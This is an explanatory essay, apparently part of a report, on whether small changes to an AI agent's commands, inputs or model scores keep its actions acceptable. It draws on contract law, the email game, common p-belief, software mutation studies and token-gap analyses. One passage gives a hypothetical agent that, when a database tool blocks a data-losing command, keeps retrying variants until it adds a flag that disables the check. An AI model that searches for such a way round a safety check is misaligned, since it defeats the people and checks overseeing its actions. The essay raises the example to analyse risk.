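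The law here no longer treats every difference alike, but there is still a sharp line, now in a different place, between a reply that forms a contract and one that doesn't. If the buyer makes acceptance expressly conditional on the seller's agreement to the new terms, the reply becomes a counter-offer again. The number of changed words is a poor guide to a change's importance, because a six-word clause that removes a warranty can matter more than two pages about invoices.

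Letters of credit follow a stricter rule. A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay a seller who presents certain documents, such as proof of shipment and a certificate of quality. The bank examines only the documents, not the goods. In *Equitable Trust Company of New York v Dawson Partners* (1927), buyers of vanilla beans had asked for a certificate of quality from "experts". The telegraph code used for the instruction didn't distinguish singular from plural, and the bank paid on a certificate from one expert for a shipment that was mostly rubbish.

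The House of Lords held that the buyers didn't have to reimburse the bank. Lord Sumner said there was no room for "documents which are almost the same, or which will do just as well". His reasoning applies well to an executor. A bank clerk doesn't know the vanilla trade and can't tell whether a second expert is a formality or the buyer's main protection against fraud. Without knowing how fast V falls as the documents change, the bank can't calculate a safe radius larger than zero.

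Banking rules now allow small differences in some terms of a letter of credit. Under UCP 600, the International Chamber of Commerce's rules for these credits, "about" or "approximately" before an amount or quantity allows a difference of up to 10 percent. Even without those words, a shipment measured by weight or volume may generally differ by up to 5 percent, as long as the payment doesn't exceed the credit amount. The 5 percent allowance doesn't apply when the credit specifies a number of individual items. A buyer can use 95 tonnes of wheat almost as well as 100, but a buyer of 20 machines may need all 20. For this narrow set of changes, the rules define how to measure a difference and how large it can be, which correspond to the distance and radius in a robustness guarantee.

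### Why more confirmations may not help

People who fear a misunderstanding often ask for confirmation. But in the electronic mail game, an example the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1989, people act as if they had received no confirmations, however many they receive.

A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, explain the problem of common knowledge using two generals who must attack together. The same structure applies to two firms, run by Ann and Ben, that might launch a joint product.

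The market is good with probability 0.9 and poor with probability 0.1, and only Ann can see which it is. If both firms launch in a good market, each gains 1. A firm that launches alone or in a poor market loses 10, and a firm that stays out gets 0. Even in a good market, launching is worthwhile only for someone who is at least 10/11 (about 91 percent) sure that the other firm will launch too.

If the market is good, Ann's computer automatically emails Ben's. His computer confirms, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1 percent chance of going astray, and the exchange stops when one does. Both of them can see how many messages their own computer has sent. They then decide separately:

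1. If the market is poor, Ann knows this and stays out.
2. Suppose Ben has received nothing. Either the market is poor, with probability 0.1, or it is good and Ann's message went astray, with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. The chance of a poor market is therefore 0.1/0.109, or 92 percent, and Ben stays out.
3. Suppose Ann has sent one message and received no confirmation. Either her message went astray, with probability 0.01, or it arrived and Ben's confirmation went astray, with probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The first is slightly more likely, and in that case Ben stays out by step 2. The chance that he will launch is below one half, so Ann stays out.
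4. Suppose Ben has received Ann's first message and confirmed it, but has heard nothing since. It is slightly more likely that his confirmation went astray than that her next message did. If it did, Ann stays out by step 3, so Ben stays out as well.
5. The same reasoning applies after the next message, and after every later one.

Neither firm ever launches. In a good market an average of 99 messages arrive, so both firms usually know that the market is good, know that the other knows, and so on for dozens of levels. If the good market were common knowledge, launching together would be an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm could gain by changing only its own decision. More reliable email doesn't help, because the argument still holds if only one message in a million is lost and the exchange lasts for about a million messages.

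Suppose we measure the distance from common knowledge as 1/n, where n is the number of messages that have arrived. After 1,000 messages the distance is 0.001, but the firms still do the opposite of what they could do under common knowledge. The distance can be as small as we like while the change in behaviour stays the same size, so there is no Lipschitz constant. This is a worse failure than that of the `rm` command with the stray space, which did have one.

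The result depends on Ann and Ben each reconsidering once the messages stop. Suppose they instead committed in advance to a rule that Ann launches whenever the market is good and Ben launches whenever he has received a message. Both would launch 89 percent of the time, and Ann would launch alone only 0.9 percent of the time. Morris and Shin conclude that coordination should be easier for computers that follow fixed protocols than for people with interests of their own. Two AI agents that negotiate for different companies may be more like the people, particularly if each can revise its plan after every message.

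### A measure of closeness that works

Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, proposed using probability to measure closeness to common knowledge. For a given probability p, such as 0.95, an event is common p-belief when each person assigns it a probability of at least p, assigns a probability of at least p to everyone doing so, and so on. Like common knowledge, this requires infinitely many levels, but each level allows some doubt.

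Instead of checking infinitely many levels one by one, it is enough to find an event F such that, whenever F happens, everyone gives F and the original event each a probability of at least p (Oyama, 2015, *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs*).

Now suppose Ann's computer sends one message and Ben's sends no confirmation. Let F be the event that the market is good and the message arrives. When F happens, both are certain that the market is good, Ben is certain of F, and Ann gives F a probability of 0.99. The good market is therefore common 0.99-belief, which is above the 10/11 that each firm needs. Ann can launch whenever her computer sends the message and Ben whenever his receives it, and neither would gain by doing anything else.

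So one unconfirmed message can achieve what a hundred confirmations can't. When the computers keep confirming, whoever is waiting for the next message always thinks it slightly more likely than not that their own last message was lost. Morris and Shin show that it is then never common p-belief that the market is good, for any p of one half or more.

Monderer and Samet's result applies to any game with finitely many players and actions. If every player would lose by deviating from an equilibrium under common knowledge, it remains an equilibrium when the payoffs are only common p-belief, as long as p is close enough to 1. If we measure distance as 1 − p, the joint launch in the example has a radius of 1 − 10/11, or about 0.09. This radius serves the same purpose as m/L, and it also shrinks as the loss from a mistake grows. If the loss from launching alone were 1,000 instead of 10, the radius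 would be about 0.001.

The result shows that the firms can coordinate, but they may not, because both staying out is also an equilibrium. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) adds a mediator who informs both players in the same way, which also makes coordination possible if messages rarely fail.

Sharing the losses also affects whether the firms can coordinate. Suppose a lone launch in a good market cost both firms 10, not just the one that launched. Each firm would then want to launch if it thought the other was at least 48 percent likely to do so. Morris and Shin prove that when losses are shared this way, firms can coordinate under any system of messages if a poor market is unlikely enough. With a 1 percent chance of a poor market, there is an equilibrium in which both launch at least 89 percent of the time.

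#### Measures that look similar and fail

Two situations need not be close even if each person's own information is nearly the same in both. *Proximity of Information in Games with Incomplete Information* (Monderer and Samet, 1996) gives an example. A whole number comes up at random, with numbers far from zero very unlikely. Each of two players can bet on "odd" or "even" and win 6 if right, or cooperate and get 4 if the other player also cooperates.

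Each player learns only that the number is one of two consecutive numbers. Player 1's pairs start with an even number, such as 2 and 3, and player 2's start with an odd one, such as 1 and 2. A bet is worth about 3 on average, so both do better by cooperating.

Now suppose player 1 can tell the numbers apart in just one very unlikely pair, 1,000 and 1,001. At 1,000, player 1 bets on "even" and wins 6 for certain. Player 2, who knows only that the number is 999 or 1,000, now sees about a 50% chance that player 1 won't cooperate. Since cooperating is then worth at most about 2, player 2 bets too. That makes betting better for player 1 at 998 and 999, and the effect spreads from pair to pair. In the only equilibrium, nobody cooperates at any number, even though the pair that player 1 can tell apart almost never comes up.

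Monderer and Samet's solution is to call two situations close if the players are very likely to share a strong common belief that everyone's information is nearly the same in both. They also prove that no less demanding notion of closeness would guarantee that equilibria change only a little. Their definition uses only what the players know, so applying it doesn't require working through every possible game. An executor also needs a distance it can calculate before it acts. But to calculate this one, it would need information about what the recipient of a message believes about the sender's beliefs, which it usually lacks.

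Small changes in wording can produce a useless measure. Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, compares common p-belief with iterated p-belief. Under iterated p-belief, I believe something with probability at least p, I believe that you believe it, I believe that you believe that I believe it, and so on, and the same holds for you. Common p-belief requires each person to believe at every level that *both* believe. The two are the same when p is 1 but can differ when p is lower, because someone can be 60 percent sure of each of two things and much less sure that both are true.

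Morris shows that for any p below 1, an event can be iterated p-belief nearly all the time and yet never be common belief at any level above one half. A designer who used iterated p-belief to measure how well two agents understood each other could therefore get near-perfect readings even though the conditions for acting together were never met.

Researchers are still proposing new measures of how close people are to common knowledge. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian, 2026) uses two numbers, δ and ε.

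#### When a continuous choice makes things worse

Common p-belief is no longer enough when people choose from a continuum. In Morris and Shin's example, two friends meet somewhere along a street with an open-air bar at one end (position 0) and a restaurant at the other (position 1). Both prefer the bar in dry weather and the restaurant in wet weather. One friend lives there and sees the weather, while the other relies on a forecast that is wrong 1 percent of the time.

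Each friend does best to stand at the average of the places where the other might be. In dry weather the local friend therefore stands 99 percent of the way from the visitor's wet-weather spot to the visitor's dry-weather spot, and in wet weather only 1 percent of the way. This makes the gap between the local's two spots 98 percent as wide as the gap between the visitor's. By the same reasoning, the visitor's gap is 98 percent as wide as the local's. Both can be true only if the gaps are zero, so the friends have to meet at the same place whatever the weather.

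If they could choose only the bar or the restaurant, the problem would disappear. Each would go to the bar when dry weather seemed likely and to the restaurant otherwise, and they would miss each other 1 percent of the time. Discreteness helps here because a small doubt isn't enough to move anyone from one end of the street to the other. Being able to make small adjustments usually makes a machine's safety easier to guarantee, but it can undo an agreement between two people who must guess each other's adjustments.

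### Social changes with small effects

The effects of an agent's writing often change gradually with its wording. An invitation that opens with "Hi all" instead of "Dear colleagues" may seem slightly less formal, and adding a sentence about parking makes it slightly longer. A curt reply may annoy its reader a little, and a curter one a little more. If an executor rewrites an approved message in these ways, the approver will usually be about as happy with the result.

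Small price differences often behave the same way. If a manager has approved a purchase of chairs at €100 each, paying €101 costs her 1 percent more, and she could state how much extra she would accept. The seller's reply is still a yes or a no, but the chance of a yes may change gradually. If each euro off the offer lowers that chance by two percentage points, the average result varies smoothly with the price. A guarantee about the average could be enough for an agent that buys chairs every week, but it would be less useful to someone bidding once for a house, because a single bid either succeeds or fails.

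Wording that seems to affect only tone can have legal force. In England, "subject to contract" in a letter about a property sale normally means that neither side is bound yet. An AI agent that deleted the phrase to make the letter friendlier might commit the buyer it works for to the purchase.

Most messages mix details that barely affect V with details that affect it a lot. In an email that accepts an offer, the greeting can vary a good deal without changing V much, but changing the recipient or the price, or adding or removing the word "not", can change V a lot. As with the `rm` command, a distance that only counts changes can't distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones.

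## How much software behaviour does vary smoothly

Reports of deleted databases and mistaken orders show that one small change can do great harm, but they don't show how often small changes are harmless. To find out, researchers have deliberately changed software and counted the results. They have also proved limits on the effects of certain changes. Both kinds of evidence are relevant to an old belief that software is discontinuous by nature.

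### The old belief

In 1985, David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the US government on software for a proposed missile defence because he thought nobody could make that software trustworthy. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) explains why software is less reliable than other things engineers build. Parnas writes that in a system that follows continuous functions, small changes in inputs cause "correspondingly small changes in outputs", so an engineer can rule out surprises by calculation. Engineers can test every state of a machine that has only a few discrete states, such as a simple traffic light. A computer chip has far more states, but it consists largely of copies of small circuits, and engineers can test each kind of circuit completely. Software has a vast number of states, little repetition and no continuity, so none of these methods works. Parnas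 called this a fundamental difference that better technology would not remove.

He attributes too much to continuity. A double pendulum moves continuously, yet a millimetre's difference in its starting position can grow to a metre. He describes something closer to a Lipschitz bound with a modest constant.

Dijkstra (1988), in *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, illustrates the same contrast with a hammer, which we test on the smallest and largest nails and then trust for the sizes in between. We can't trust programs this way, he argues, because changing a single bit can have the most drastic consequences. He says computing has "no meaningful metric in which 'small' changes and 'small' effects go hand in hand", and never will. If he is right, no distance d can give an executor a useful certified radius.

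A passed test or an approved action settles one case and leaves neighbouring cases open. Hamlet examined this problem for software testing in *Continuity in Software Systems* (2002). A correct result for one input is some evidence about nearby inputs if the program is continuous, but may be no evidence otherwise, so it would help to check for continuity first. *Continuity and Robustness of Programs* (Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman, 2012) quotes Hamlet's conclusion that mechanically testing for continuity is "not possible in practice" when a program contains loops, as nearly all useful programs do.

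*Continuity Analysis of Floating Point Software* (Bushnell, 2011), a set of NASA slides, describes how the computers of F-22 fighter jets crashed in February 2007 as the jets crossed the International Date Line. In Bushnell's simplified diagram, the software checks whether the longitude has changed by more than one degree since the last reading. If it has, all the computers crash. At the equator, a jet that flies from 179.999° east to 179.999° west covers only about 220 metres, but if the software represents western longitudes as negative numbers, the reading changes by almost 360 degrees.

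The jet moved smoothly, but subtracting one longitude from the other measured that movement poorly. Measuring the angle the short way round the globe would have given 0.002 degrees. Some discontinuities in software therefore come from the choice of distance measure, so Dijkstra's "never" may be too strong.

### Programs with a provable bound

Software is usually called discontinuous because programs branch. A tiny change in input can switch an instruction of the form "if this condition holds, do A, otherwise do B" from A to B. Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that this matters only if A and B give different results where the switch happens.

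Sorting is their main example. Sorting the list (5, 9, 6) gives (5, 6, 9). If each number changes by at most 2, the list might become (7, 8, 5), which sorts to (5, 7, 8). The number in each position of the sorted list has changed by at most 2. The same bound holds for every list, so sorting has a Lipschitz constant of 1 when the distance between two lists of equal length is the largest change in any one item.

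To prove such a bound, Chaudhuri and colleagues first check that a program has no jumps. For each branch, they show that A and B are both continuous and agree wherever a tiny change could flip the condition. One of their examples halves x if x is greater than 2 and otherwise computes −5x + 11. Both formulas give 1 at x = 2, so there is no jump. The steeper formula has a slope of −5, so L is 5.

Bubble sort orders a list by repeatedly comparing two neighbouring numbers and swapping them if the left one is larger. A tiny change can flip that condition only when the two numbers are equal, and swapping equal numbers changes nothing. A small change might also make a loop stop a round earlier or later, so the proof of continuity shows that any extra rounds would have no effect.

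Dijkstra's own shortest-path algorithm was one of the harder cases. It processes places on a map in order of their distance from the start, and a tiny change in the distances can reorder places that are tied, so a single round of the loop can have a very different result. The proof avoids this problem by treating all the tied rounds as one block, since the block's result doesn't depend on their order.

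Chaudhuri and colleagues built these rules into a mostly automatic tool and tested it on 13 algorithms. The tool proved 11 of them continuous, including three shortest-path algorithms and several sorting methods, though not quicksort. For 9 of the 11, it also found the best possible Lipschitz constant. Its worst bound, for the Floyd–Warshall shortest-path algorithm, was exponential in the cube of the input size, which is far too large to certify anything useful.

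The researchers already knew that all 13 algorithms were continuous, so the result of 11 out of 13 measures how well the tool works, not how common continuity is. Chaudhuri and colleagues write that complete software systems are "rarely continuous".

#### Smooth totals and abrupt choices

Even so, a proved bound could be useful to an executor. Suppose a delivery firm's map has 10 roads, the fastest route takes 60 minutes, and the approver accepts any journey of up to 75 minutes. Chaudhuri and colleagues show that if no road's travel time changes by more than some amount, the fastest route's time changes by at most that amount times the number of roads. L is therefore 10, the margin is 15 minutes, and the certified radius is 1.5 minutes per road. If no road's travel time changes by more than 1.5 minutes, the executor can rerun the program knowing that the new fastest route will take at most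 75 minutes.

However, the program also returns the route, which has no such bound. If the best route takes 60 minutes and the next best takes 61, a two-minute delay on the first raises the shortest time by only one minute but sends the driver along entirely different roads. The new route might cross a bridge that is too weak for the lorry. The bound on journey time is therefore not enough for an approver who also cares about the bridge.

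In the knapsack problem, a program picks the most valuable set of items it can afford. The total value changes smoothly with the items' values, but it can jump when their costs or the budget change. For example, if the budget is €1,000 and the only item for sale is a €1,000 machine, cutting the budget by one cent reduces the value of the purchase to zero.

Chaudhuri and colleagues also set the distance between lists of different lengths to infinity, so adding an item to a list doesn't count as a small change, and the bound for sorting doesn't cover it. Adding a recipient to an email or a folder to a delete command is a change of this kind.

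These results refute Dijkstra's claim if we apply it to every program and every kind of change, but they don't refute his point about bits. In a 16-bit number, flipping the lowest bit of 1,000 gives 1,001, while flipping the highest gives 33,768. The sorted output changes a little after the first flip and a lot after the second, although each flip alters one bit. Sorting varies smoothly because we measure changes by numerical size, which doesn't work for room names or account numbers.

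### Random changes to a program's text

Executors also rewrite commands and scripts. Changes to text have no natural numerical size, but we can make many small edits and count how many matter.

Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012), in *Software Mutational Robustness*, tested the effect of small edits on 22 programs, ranging from 30-line sorting routines to widely used software such as a web server and an image editor. Each edit copied, deleted or swapped one randomly chosen statement, or one instruction in the compiled version. They made at least 200 edited versions of each program for each type of edit and ran the program's own tests on them. An edit counted as neutral if the program still compiled and passed every test.

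To avoid inflating the result, the researchers edited only code that the tests ran, since changes to unused code would rarely make a test fail. If several versions compiled to the same instructions, the researchers counted them only once, which removed many cosmetic changes.

On average, 36.8 percent of the edits were neutral. Across the 22 programs, the figure ranged from 21.2 to 90.4 percent. The highest was for an image-handling program whose ten tests ran only about 15 percent of its statements. Schulte and colleagues conclude that software is inherently robust to random changes, contrary to what they call "prevailing folk wisdom".

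Weak tests explain some of this. Large real-world programs, whose tests ran an average of 38 percent of the code, scored 43.7 percent on average. The score was 29.8 percent for four smaller programs that researchers had tested very thoroughly, and 26.7 percent for four sorting programs with complete test coverage. Even with the best tests, about a quarter of the edits did no detectable harm.

Schulte and colleagues examined 35 neutral versions of bubble sort by hand to check whether those edits were harmless. All 35 still sorted correctly. In 10, the edit changed internal values that didn't affect the result, and 6 did unnecessary work. The largest group, with 12 versions, printed different spaces or line breaks between the numbers, which was harmless because the program's specification didn't set the spacing. In the `rm` command, by contrast, a space separates one target from the next.

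Schulte and colleagues also ran the edited versions of bubble sort through a minimal test that checked only whether the program compiled and ran without crashing. About 85 percent passed, compared with 26 to 27 percent for the full tests. So more than half of the edits seem to have produced a program that ran normally but gave a wrong answer. An executor that treats the absence of an error message as a sign of success would have accepted them.

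#### 250 edits away

Schulte and colleagues then took 100 neutral versions of insertion sort, another simple sorting method, and edited each one repeatedly, keeping an edit only if the program still passed its tests. They eventually had 100 working versions, each 250 edits from the original, which had only 175 instructions.

By contrast, about three quarters of the single edits in the main test of insertion sort broke it. A program 250 edits away can therefore work even though most programs one edit away don't. A certificate based on the number of edits would have to reject all the distant versions along with the broken ones nearby.

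The researchers could get that far only by testing after every edit, much as SafeOpt measures each new decision. An executor could do the same if it can run a full test suite on a copy of the program, but not if it is sending emails or deleting live data, because the feedback then comes after the damage is done.

An edited program can pass the same tests as the original and still behave differently in ways that matter. In a further experiment, Schulte and colleagues planted five bugs in each of 11 programs and generated 5,000 neutral versions of each program without using any test that could detect the bugs. In 8 of the programs, at least one version repaired a planted bug, and the random edits repaired 12 of the 55 bugs in total. Random edits could also do new damage that the tests don't detect.

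### Disturbing a program while it runs

The text of an action can stay the same while the state of the computer changes, as happened when a script ran on junctions instead of ordinary folders. The experiments closest to this alter a program's internal values while it runs.

In *Correctness Attraction*, Danglot, Preux and colleagues (2016) disturbed ten programs in this way. They explored the possible disturbances systematically rather than sampling them at random. They checked the results with "perfect oracles", which determine exactly whether an output is correct and so avoid the main weakness of ordinary test suites. Many of the disturbances left the output correct, a tendency they named "correctness attraction".

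Some calculations recover from errors because each step corrects the one before. For example, a program can find the square root of 2 by starting with a guess x and repeatedly replacing it with the average of x and 2/x. From 1.5 it goes to 1.4167 and then to 1.4142. If a fault adds 1 to 1.4167, making it 2.4167, the next steps give 1.6221, 1.4275, 1.4143 and 1.4142, so the program still reaches the right answer, a few steps late.

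Some of the software that agents use can recover in a similar way. If a program that copies a folder to a backup disk misses a file, its next run will copy it. But no later step reverses a payment to the wrong account or an email to the wrong person. The effect of a disturbance depends on how the rest of the process handles it. The same was true of the machines that Henzinger and colleagues studied, where changing one letter of the input could change either one letter of the output or all of them.

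### From most changes to every change

A single harmful neighbour limits a certified radius, and none of the 22 programs in the mutation experiment survived all of its edits. If the approver requires a program to pass its tests, and distance is the number of edits, then the certified radius was less than one edit for every program, including the one that survived 90 percent of its edits.

The `rm` command shows how rare harmful neighbours can be. Replacing, inserting or deleting one character in `rm -rf build/*` can produce 2,741 different commands, using the 95 printable characters on a standard English keyboard. At least two of these delete nearly the whole project. `rm -rf build/ *` has a stray space before the asterisk, and `rm -rf build *` has a space in place of the slash. Many of the others fail, for instance because they misspell `rm`.

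Suppose an engineer tested a random sample of 300 of the 2,741 commands on a copy of the project. The sample would have about an 80 percent chance of missing both of these commands. If it missed them and no other command in it did any harm, she could use standard statistics to conclude with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 1 percent of the one-character changes are harmful. The two commands are consistent with that conclusion, since they make up less than 0.1 percent of the total, but they would be just as dangerous to run.

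The same limit affects attempts to check continuity by sampling. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe a method by Jha and Raskhodnikova that runs a program on chosen inputs and, with high probability, distinguishes programs whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1 from those that are far from having that property. A program that breaks the bound on only a few inputs is in neither group, so the method may pass it.

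A low average rate of harm may be good enough for some actions, such as routine purchases, but an approver would still need to know that the rate applies to the changes her agent actually makes.

#### Changes with a purpose

An agent's changes aren't a random sample, which helps in some ways. A capable model rarely misspells a command and usually has a sensible reason for changing one, so tests with random edits may overestimate how often an agent's changes go wrong.

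An executor changes an action because something blocked the original, and sometimes that was a safety check. Suppose a database tool blocks a command because it would lose data, and the executor has ten possible ways to change the command. Nine are harmless, but the tool still blocks the command. The tenth adds a flag that turns the check off. An executor that tried only one change, picked at random, would do harm 10 percent of the time, but one that keeps trying until the command succeeds will always end up using the flag.

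In this example, 90 percent of the neighbouring commands are harmless, but the outcome is still always bad because searching for a command that works leads to the dangerous one. Schulte and colleagues acknowledge a related limit on their own figures, writing that a competent programmer could probably design edits that reach any chosen level of robustness. The share of harmless changes depends on who or what chooses them, as well as on the software.

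#### Which changes are the harmless ones

Many single edits to software have no effect, some programs repair errors as they run, and some have proven bounds on how much their numerical results can change. This evidence contradicts the strong claim that small changes to software generally have large effects. An executor that stopped to check every altered character would ask many unnecessary questions.

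The evidence is less useful for deciding which questions the executor could skip. If the change is to a numerical argument and the program has a proven bound, the executor can calculate the answer in advance. For most other changes, the researchers learned that an edit was harmless by running the edited program and checking the result. No general algorithm can tell whether an edit is harmless by comparing the original text with the edited one, because whether two programs always behave the same is undecidable. For particular commands the comparison is often easy, but it requires knowing what each part does.

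## From the model's scores to the chosen action

A language model writes an executor's commands one token at a time. Although the numbers inside the model vary smoothly, a small disturbance to the model can cause a large change in what the agent does. Suppose an agent that is supposed to work on test files has written `cd /srv/`, and the next token could be `test` or `live`. If the two tokens have nearly equal scores, a small disturbance can switch the choice from `test` to `live` and send the agent to the wrong directory.

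1. The model turns the text so far into long lists of numbers and combines them, layer by layer, into a score for every token it knows. These scores are called logits. Suppose `test` scores 3.10, `live` scores 3.05, and every other token scores far lower.
2. A formula converts the logits into probabilities, here 51.2 percent for `test` and 48.8 percent for `live`.
3. A rule picks one token. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always picks the one with the highest score.
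4. The agent's software adds that token to the text, and the model scores the next one. This repeats until the call is complete.
5. The software runs the call.

The first two steps are smooth. Attention layers have no Lipschitz constant that holds for every input, but they have a finite one over any limited range of inputs. Suppose a disturbance lowers the score of `test` by 0.03 and raises that of `live` by the same amount. The probability of `live` rises by only 1.5 percentage points, to 50.2 percent, but the agent now works on the live files.

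Smoothness ends at the third step, where a token is picked. Two sets of logits that differ by only a millionth can produce different tokens, and any two different commands are at least one edit apart. No finite Lipschitz constant can bound how much the output of this step changes relative to the change in logits.

Many agents instead pick tokens at random according to their probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and a temperature of zero means greedy decoding. Random picking makes the average result smooth. If V is 1 for the test folder and 0 for the live one, the disturbance lowers the average V only from 0.512 to 0.498. But each run still uses one folder or the other, and even without the disturbance, the chance of using the wrong one is 49 percent, which no sensible approver would accept.

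### How large a lead protects a choice

A small disturbance doesn't change the model's choice if the best option's score is far enough ahead. An appendix to *ReplayLens* gives the condition. Let g be the gap between the highest and second-highest scores, let δ be the size of the disturbance to the model's internal values, and let K be the most that any score can change per unit of disturbance. K limits changes in the model's scores for its options, whereas L limits changes in the approver's score V.

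1. The leading score falls by at most K · δ.
2. Any rival's score rises by at most K · δ.
3. The gap therefore shrinks by at most 2K · δ, and the choice cannot change if g > 2K · δ.

Suppose a shop's agent scores looking up an order at 5.0, cancelling it at 4.4 and refunding it at 1.0. The gap between the top two is 0.6. If K is 2 and δ is 0.1, each score moves by at most 0.2. Looking up the order still scores at least 4.8 and cancelling it at most 4.6, so the agent still looks up the order. If δ is 0.2, the two scores could become 4.6 and 4.8, and the agent could cancel the order.

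The same condition limits how many decisions a disturbance can change. If an agent makes 200 decisions and only 6 have a gap of 2K · δ or less, at most 3 percent of the decisions can change. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) proved an earlier version of the condition for controllers whose networks have a K of 1, where a disturbance smaller than half the gap cannot change the controller's choice.

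Above the limit, the agent takes the same action, which has the same effect if the state of the computer hasn't changed. Below the limit, the inequality gives no information about how acceptable the new action is. The runner-up, the action that the model scores second highest, could be the worst one available from the approver's point of view, so the inequality can't provide graceful degradation.

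Applying it to a real agent requires numbers for g, K and δ. *ReplayLens* reports no measured gaps or disturbance sizes for hosted models, which customers use over the internet without access to their internal values. Its experiments on these models, including GPT-6 Astra, alter the agent's records of past results and count how many decisions change. Swapping the recorded results between actions changed the models' decisions, as it should if they use those results, but moving intact records to new positions did not.

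### Rounding errors

A model's scores can change even if its input doesn't. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in bfloat16, a compact number format that many language models use. Adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adding 1 gives about 1.008, but adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 gives exactly 1, because each number alone is too small to change the rounded total. The order of additions depends on the hardware and on how many requests the server processes together, which the customer usually can't control.

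Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 setups that differed in the type and number of processors and in the number of requests per batch. On a mathematics competition, the accuracy of one small reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the setups. When the model ran with more precise 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation was zero. The competition has only 30 problems, so 9 points is about three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point.

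They also show where two answers to the same question diverged. In one run, the model gave "know" 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In the other, it gave "have" 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent. The model then continued from a different word in each run, so the answers could grow further apart.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured the gaps. They had a small model make 32,640 next-token predictions, first with each text on its own and then with the texts in batches of 32. The leading token changed in 62 cases (0.19 percent), all with a gap below 0.05. Only 4.3 percent of all the predictions had a gap that small.

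Even a low rate of change per token can add up over a long text. In another of their tests, the small model answered 256 mathematics questions both one at a time and in batches. About 0.65 percent of tokens changed, but 53.8 percent of the answers differed somewhere. Independent errors would produce roughly the same result, since a 0.65 percent risk at each of 119 tokens, the average answer length, gives a total risk of about 54 percent.

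Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty then trained the model to leave wider gaps. The number of changed tokens fell by 35 percent, and the share of answers that differed fell to 38.1 percent, but accuracy also fell, from 35.9 to 33.1 percent. A guarantee would need a gap larger than any at which a token still changed, and the largest such gap was 0.5 before this training and 0.625 after it.

With 32-bit numbers, rounding errors changed none of the 32,640 predictions, but Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty estimate that this precision takes about twice as much memory and computation. It ensures only that identical inputs give identical outputs, so a slightly different input can still change the pick.

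### Small disturbances to the input

In *Entropy-informed Decoding*, Evans, Ganesh and Ardon (2026) tested how smoothly a model responds to changes in its input. They took 100 prompts from mathematics, science and programming tests and made small random changes to the embeddings. For each change, they measured the shift in the next-token probabilities and the change in the continuation's log-likelihood, which reflects the probability the model assigns to the text that follows. A line fitted to the results had a slope of 0.04. In 95 percent of cases, the log-likelihood changed by at most about 1.5 times the shift in probabilities.

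They also say that minor edits and paraphrases cause modest shifts in next-token probabilities. This supports the view that the model's calculations are smooth up to the picking step. It doesn't provide a K for a guarantee, because 5 percent of the alterations had a steeper effect and a guarantee has to cover the steepest. Evans and colleagues caution that their smoothness assumption may not hold for discontinuous rewards. An approval score that drops from 1 to 0 when `test` becomes `live` is such a reward.

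The method used by Evans and colleagues relies on entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the options. They found that entropy changed little under small disturbances, but the model's choice can change even when entropy doesn't. If `test` falls from 51 to 49 percent and `live` rises from 49 to 51, the entropy is the same, but `live` is now the more probable option.

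### When a tool returns something wrong

Tools can also give agents false information. Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, studied how this affects an agent's next action. They used simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, in which an agent has 16 tools and can also reply to the customer. For each task, they replayed the correct actions up to a point where the agent looks up an order. They then altered the tool's response and calculated the probability that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, assigned to each of the 17 possible actions.

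Given the true response, the model put nearly all its probability on one next action, with a median entropy of about 0.005 nats out of a possible 2.83. If a single other action held all the remaining probability, the leading action would have about 99.94 percent, a gap of 7.4 in log-probability. The rounding errors that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured would be far too small to close that gap.

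Xu and colleagues tested three faults. The table shows how often each fault changed the leading action at the next step, counting only tasks in which the model was not already almost certain. The last column covers all changes from that step onward.

| Fault | Change to the tool's response | Leading action changed | Where the changes led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed call | An error message replaces the whole response | 15 of 22 tasks | 16 of 28 led to a tool that reads the data again |
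| False order status | One valid status replaces another | 6 of 20 tasks | 9 of 15 led to a tool that changes data, none to one that reads it again |
| False payment identifier | A well-formed identifier that isn't the customer's replaces the real one | 0 of 16 tasks | No changes |

The failed call altered the response most, but it usually led the model to check the order again. The false status altered only one field, yet more than half of the resulting changes led to an action such as modifying an order. The size of a disturbance is therefore a poor predictor of how dangerous the agent's reaction will be. In two tasks with a false status, the model's probabilities also went from nearly all on one action to an entropy above 0.5 nats, so even a strong preference for one action can weaken when the input changes.

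An agent should take an order's status into account, because the status determines what the shop's rules allow. If the rules allow cancellation only before dispatch, for example, the agent should respond differently to "pending" and "delivered". A change of action after a false status therefore isn't necessarily a flaw in the model. When the status is false, the agent has no safe way to choose its response unless it checks another source.

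The zero for the payment identifier is weak evidence of safety, because Xu and colleagues scored only the choice of tool and not its arguments. An agent could choose the right refund tool and still copy the false identifier into the call. The experiment also replayed fixed actions instead of letting the agent continue on its own, and it covered one model in one kind of shop. It shows which way a fault can push a decision, but not how often a deployed agent would do harm.

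### How stable whole tasks are

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models from three companies on complete tasks. One set consisted of 165 general problems that required web browsing and handling files. The other had 26 customer-service tasks. They disturbed the agents in three ways:

- For fault robustness, tools failed with a probability of 20 percent, for instance by returning an error.
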